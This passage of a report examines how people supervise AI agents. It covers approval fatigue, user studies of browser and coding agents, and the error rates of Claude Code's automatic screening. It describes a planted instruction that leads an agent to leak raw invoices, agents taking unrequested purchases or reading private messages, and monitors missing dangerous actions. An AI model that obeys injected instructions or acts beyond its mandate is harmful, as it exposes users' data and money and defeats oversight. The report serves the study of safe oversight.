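Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

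To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish.

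The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py allows whatever code the script contains.

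Experienced users also supervise differently. In a 2026 Anthropic study described by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

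### People supervising a browser agent

Magentic-UI is a browser agent from Microsoft Research with most of the controls described in earlier sections. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to reverse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

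In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a basket, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when comparing aquarium tickets with annual passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none worked out the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

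An approval prompt would not have prevented the aquarium mistakes, because estimating a price is not an irreversible action. The user could still lose money later by buying the wrong tickets, and a prompt before that purchase would probably show the correct price for those tickets.

The second study compared ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said this was because the agent's process looked reasonable.

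In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with one modelled on the original. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. But their average confidence in those wrong judgements rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

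*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how people respond to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. People who did the tasks themselves fell for these designs more often than people who supervised an agent in all but two of the 16 tasks. However, the supervisors were also less aware of the designs, because they focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

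*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI with an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. The first study found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses. Users who don't notice a lapse can't decide to be more careful at the right moment.

### Judging a single request

An agent's request can look harmless even when it is for something the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, so the user can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

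Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
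| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants who received more information made fewer serious mistakes but took about twice as long. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows is uncertain; after adjustment, the results are compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who do not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of these participants agreed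 to a phone call to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they let through 32% of the unrequested actions.

The table compares how often people caught a bad action or answer in these studies.

| What people reviewed | How common the bad items were | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from a coding agent | One per session | 14% |
| Requests from an office agent, with a short description | Half | 45% |
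| The same requests, with the combined effect stated | Half | 76% |
| Finished answers from a browser agent | Half | 54% |
| Everyday actions, with approval for each | 7 in 18 | 60% |

None of these rates is close to 98%. If Operator asked before 92% of consequential actions and users caught 60% of the mistakes it asked about, confirmations would prevent about 55% of the mistakes, well below OpenAI's estimate of 90%.

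The rate was lowest where bad requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many ways to show that rarity was the cause, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Attacks on a real browser agent would presumably be much rarer than in any of these tests.

### The burden on users

Atlas's logged-in mode left security decisions to users, which Willison called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". To decide whether a task is safe, a user would have to predict which pages the agent will read and whether somebody has planted instructions there.

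The companies respond that the user is only one of several defences. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, listed the user's controls alongside model training, overlapping guardrails, systems that detect attacks and a rapid response to new ones. Google asks for confirmation only at particular steps and combines it with other checks. Willison replied that several layers could create a false sense of security, because a determined attacker needs to find only one way through.

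Google gives users a larger role than this answer suggests. On its help page, Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and warns that its safeguards are not intended to replace it. It also holds users responsible for what Gemini does.

Constant monitoring removes much of the reason for using an agent. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Someone who does this with auto browse takes responsibility for actions they didn't see, and has to rely on prompts to learn about the important ones.

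### Fewer and more specific prompts

Detailed prompts take longer to read, so they are practical only if there are fewer of them. At the median times measured by Hossain and colleagues, 20 short prompts a day would take about five and a half minutes, and 20 detailed ones about 11 minutes. A company could therefore use detailed prompts without taking more of users' time if it cut the number to 10. But it would have to choose which 10 actions no longer need approval, and the agent would sometimes get one of those wrong.

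*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also state whether the user can undo the action, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky. For example, archiving an email and permanently deleting it both change a mailbox, but only the permanent deletion deserves much thought.

Users may also want options besides approving or refusing. In the first Magentic-UI study, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Without that option, a user may, for example, accept a hotel that is slightly too expensive because refusing could end the task.

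### Plans and standing permissions

A user who approves a plan makes one decision instead of many, while still thinking about the task. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also control agents in advance, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent. Claude Code users are willing to reject plans, which suggests that they take plan approval seriously.

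However, the user approves the plan before the agent has read the relevant pages. A plan to compare aquarium tickets would not have shown that the agent would guess a price. In the invoice example, "Send the report to the auditor" would also have looked fine. A plan limits a hijacked agent only if the software enforces it, for instance by blocking sites that the user did not approve.

Permanent permissions reduce interruptions further, but they also apply in situations the user has not considered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent is allowed to do.

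Yan tested a more careful version, in which 35 participants set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose to allow each kind of action, never allow it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they made few decisions in advance. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setup, was not reliably shorter.

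When the agent asked about an unrequested action, these participants also agreed more often, 67% of the time compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Their rules and refusals stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, while the other group stopped 60%. Yan does not establish why, but perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. They reported no less control than the other groups, so they seem not to have noticed the weaker protection.

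### Screening by a model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with automatic checks. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It works as follows:

1. A scanner looks for planted instructions in web pages, files and other outside content, and warns Claude if it finds any.
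2. Fixed rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project.
3. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on every other action and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the model examines the action again and reasons through it before answering.
5. If the model still objects, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

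The model that judges actions receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not web content or Claude's explanations. This keeps a malicious page from influencing the model directly, as with Chrome's User Alignment Critic. Anthropic measured the following error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
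| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions are real actions by Claude that went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The second stage reduced needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

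Auto mode did much better than the 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers refused only six. Having a person also review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the rate only to 89.6%, because the testers approved almost everything. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

Other tests give mixed results. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 720 times to attack Claude through planted instructions, and no attempt succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models' own resistance. The test also did not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should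 have stopped in a stress test of 128 ambiguous technical scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which auto mode does not check.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package if the instructions make the installation look like a normal part of the job.

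A screening model can also pass doubtful actions to the user, but the decision then depends on the user's judgement again. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and sent 10 to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking such actions outright would have stopped all seven, but it would also stop the agent when the user does want the lounge pass.

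### A fingerprint or PIN

Browser agents could require a fingerprint or a similar check before a payment, as 1Password does before it releases a login to Claude. The check takes slightly more effort than a click, which might make people pause.

None of the studies cited here tests whether it does. People unlock their phones with a fingerprint many times a day, usually without thinking about it, so the check may work best if it is used only for a few serious steps. If it appeared 14 times while an agent booked one trip, it would probably become as automatic as clicking a button.
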